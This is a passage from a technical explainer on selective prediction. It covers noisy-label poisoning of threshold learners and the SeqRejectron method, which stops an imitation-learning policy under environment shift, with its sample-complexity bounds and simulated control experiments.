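All of these learners discard every classifier that contradicts a label, which is safe only if the labels are correct. Suppose the classifiers are thresholds, the correct classifier f has its cutoff at 7, and the learner is given the number 3 with the wrong label 0. It then discards every threshold above 3, including f, and gives the wrong label to the numbers from 3 to 7 instead of abstaining.

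Because labels can be wrong, Heinzler's version of the unanimity rule for noisy thresholds needs a criterion for when there is enough evidence to narrow the range of possible cutoffs. The adversary can choose which inputs to insert but not their labels, which are subject to the same random errors as the labels of genuine inputs.

The 2025 thesis describes this as the first theoretical analysis of such an attack with noise. It also corrects some of the 2023 paper's arguments about the case of clean labels. For noisy labels, it explores extending the method of free sets, but it identifies obstacles and does not give a general algorithm.

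### Imitating an expert under changed conditions

When a program takes a series of actions, one wrong action can lead to situations it has never seen, where it makes further mistakes. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel et al.) introduces SeqRejectron, an extension of Rejectron that stops such a program as soon as any validator disagrees with the base policy. The program learns to imitate an expert from m complete runs in a training environment M, which include the expert's action at every step, and n runs by the same expert in a test environment N, which show only the situations. For example, a company might have full records from its own cars in one city and only dashcam videos from another.

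The two environments have the same possible situations, actions and costs, but an action may have different consequences in each. A run lasts H steps. Two quantities measure performance:

- The stopping rate is the probability that the program stops before the end of a run in M.
- The stopped regret is the program's expected cost in N before it stops, minus the expert's expected cost in N under the same stopping rule.

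They correspond to the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q. The stopped regret excludes everything that happens after the program stops.

Suppose all the training drives were on dry roads, where the expert brakes 40 metres before a bend. The base policy brakes at 40 metres on every road. Two other policies also fit the training data, but on wet roads one brakes at 60 metres and the other at 80. If the 80-metre policy is the only validator, the program hands control to a human driver 80 metres before a wet bend, where the validator first disagrees with the base policy. This is early enough whichever of the three policies the expert follows. With only the 60-metre policy as a validator, the program would keep control until 60 metres, which is too late if the expert brakes at 80. On dry roads all three policies agree, so the stopping rate is zero.

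If failing to brake when the expert brakes incurs a loss of 1, and 30% of test drives include a wet bend, the base policy could have a regret of 0.3 without a validator. With the 80-metre validator, the stopped regret is zero.

### Why separate tests at each step are wasteful

A simple approach is to run Rejectron separately for each of the H steps. If each step has a tolerance of γ, the chances of failure add up over the run. Goel and colleagues show that the stopping rate is then at most 3Hγ and the regret at most 2HγC, where C is the highest possible cost of a run. To keep both below ε, γ must be of order ε/(HC). Rejectron's sample size grows with 1/γ², so the number of runs needed is of order

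H²C² log|Π|/ε²,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and C is at least 1. For runs of 200 steps, H² is 40,000.

SeqRejectron avoids this factor by treating the whole run as one test. The base policy and the expert produce the same run until they first differ, so only the first difference matters. The validators need to disagree with the base policy no later than the expert does.

About 1/ρ validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose a rival policy is drawn at random from any distribution over the version space, and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. On a given test run, the validators are too late only if the rival disagrees with the base policy strictly before all of them do. Each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the only one to disagree first, and there may be no such policy if several tie or none ever disagrees. The probability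 that the validators are too late is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), which is below 5% for K = 20.

This assumes the learner knows how the rival is drawn. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, removes that assumption. It implies that there is a single way of drawing validator sets that works equally well against every rival, including the expert's own policy.

A single draw could still produce a poor set, so SeqRejectron draws several sets and uses all their members. For a tolerance of η = 0.05 and a 95% guarantee, it draws seven sets of up to 40 validators. As with Rejectron, the limit on the stopping rate comes from counting the possible rules, each of which contains up to 281 policies. For a class of a million policies, about 78,000 training runs are enough to limit the stopping rate to 5%. With the same number of test runs, the limit on the stopped regret is about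 27% of C.

In general, the number of policies in the rule grows like 1/η, so the bound on the stopping rate is of order log|Π|/(ηm), ignoring the dependence on δ. Setting both η and this bound to about ε gives a sample size of order log|Π|/ε², without the factor of H². This assumes that C stays fixed as runs get longer, for example because only a crash has a cost. Rejectron's lower bound covers runs of one step, so no learner can improve on 1/ε² in general.

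SeqRejectron saves data but makes the computation harder. To choose the validators, it repeatedly searches for a rival that disagrees with the base policy at least once within certain parts of the test runs. Goel and colleagues show that the step-by-step method needs only a reliable learner, which is a more familiar tool, but the amount of data it needs again depends on H.

### Policies that act at random

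Some experts don't always take the same action in the same situation. Two random policies may differ slightly at every step without a clear first disagreement, so SeqRejectron adds up the differences. It measures the difference at each step by the squared Hellinger distance,

1 − (sum over all actions of √(p × q)),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. The program stops when the total for any validator exceeds a budget θ.

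If the base policy brakes with probability 0.5 and a validator with probability 0.6, the distance is about 0.005. With θ = 0.1, the program would allow 19 such steps and stop at the 20th. For policies that never act at random, the distance is 0 when they agree and 1 when they disagree, so any θ below 1 gives the original rule.

The guarantee requires on the order of log|Π|/ε⁴ labelled runs. Goel and colleagues also prove that any proper learner, meaning one whose base policy belongs to Π, needs on the order of log|Π|/ε³. In their construction, runs have one step. The training data are spread evenly over about d/(2ε) situations, and the test data over only d of these. In each of the d situations, the expert takes a certain action with probability 1/2 + 4ε or 1/2 − 4ε. The learner can't reject all d situations, because they make up about 2ε of the training distribution. It needs about 1/ε²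 labels in each situation to tell which of the two probabilities applies. Only about one training example in d/(2ε) falls in any given situation, so the total is on the order of d/ε³. The proof's constant is so small that, for d = 10 and ε = 0.05, it rules out only training sets of one or two examples, so the result mainly shows how fast the requirement grows.

### Experts outside the policy class

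The guarantees so far assume that some policy in Π always acts as the expert does. Δ measures how far Π is from meeting this assumption. For each policy, take the probability that it differs from the expert at least once during a run, in whichever environment this is more likely. Δ is the lowest such probability in Π. This measure is demanding for long runs, since a policy that differs from the expert at one step in a thousand, independently, differs at least once in 18% of runs of 200 steps.

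SeqRejectron handles this case much as Rejectron handles imperfect labels, by letting validators contradict some of the training data at a penalty Λ. With the best settings, the stopping rate and the regret are both of order √Δ, plus terms that shrink with more data. For Δ = 1%, unlimited data, seven validators and Λ = 7, the theorem limits the average stopping rate to 61% and the average regret to 58% of C, which is as weak as Rejectron's guarantee for a 1% labelling error. The method also works if different experts produced the training and test runs, as long as one policy in Π is close to both experts.

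### Experiments with simulated control tasks

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments. The base policy learned from 30 expert runs in M. The changed environment N had a 40% heavier pendulum, a walking robot with 40% of its motor torque, or a harder mode of one of three Atari games. When the program stopped, the expert took over for the rest of the run.

The researchers trained many policies on the same 30 runs and kept the most accurate, rather than searching the whole version space. For Space Invaders and the walking robot, they also trained these policies to disagree with the base policy on the test runs. They set θ so that the program stopped in at most 5% of 100 fresh runs in M. The table shows how often the program stopped in further runs in M, and how much of the gap between the base policy's and the expert's scores in N it closed.

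| Environment | Stopping rate in M | Share of the gap closed in N |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 3.5% | 61% |
| Walking robot | 1.6% | 51% |

These scores include the expert's performance after taking over, so a program that handed over at the first step of every run in N would close the whole gap. The results therefore show that the method can detect a harmful change early while rarely stopping in M, but not that the program can do much of the work in N itself.

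Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only with the pendulum. At a stopping rate of 5% in M, SeqRejectron left 0.2% of the gap there, compared with 27% for validators picked at random from the same policies. In the other four environments, random validators and a simple vote among all the policies did about as well as SeqRejectron.

Training the policies to disagree made a larger difference. For the walking robot, policies trained this way closed 51% of the gap, while policies trained only to imitate the expert closed 16%. The Hellinger rule was also important in Space Invaders. At a stopping rate of 5% in M, it closed 68% of the gap, while counting disagreements between the policies' most likely actions closed 4%.

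The method did poorly when the change didn't lead the base policy into unfamiliar situations. It closed only 11–14% of the gap when the robot had 60% of its normal torque or was in wind. When the robot was shoved once at the start of a run, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked like those in M. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over to the expert too late gave a worse result than letting the base policy continue.
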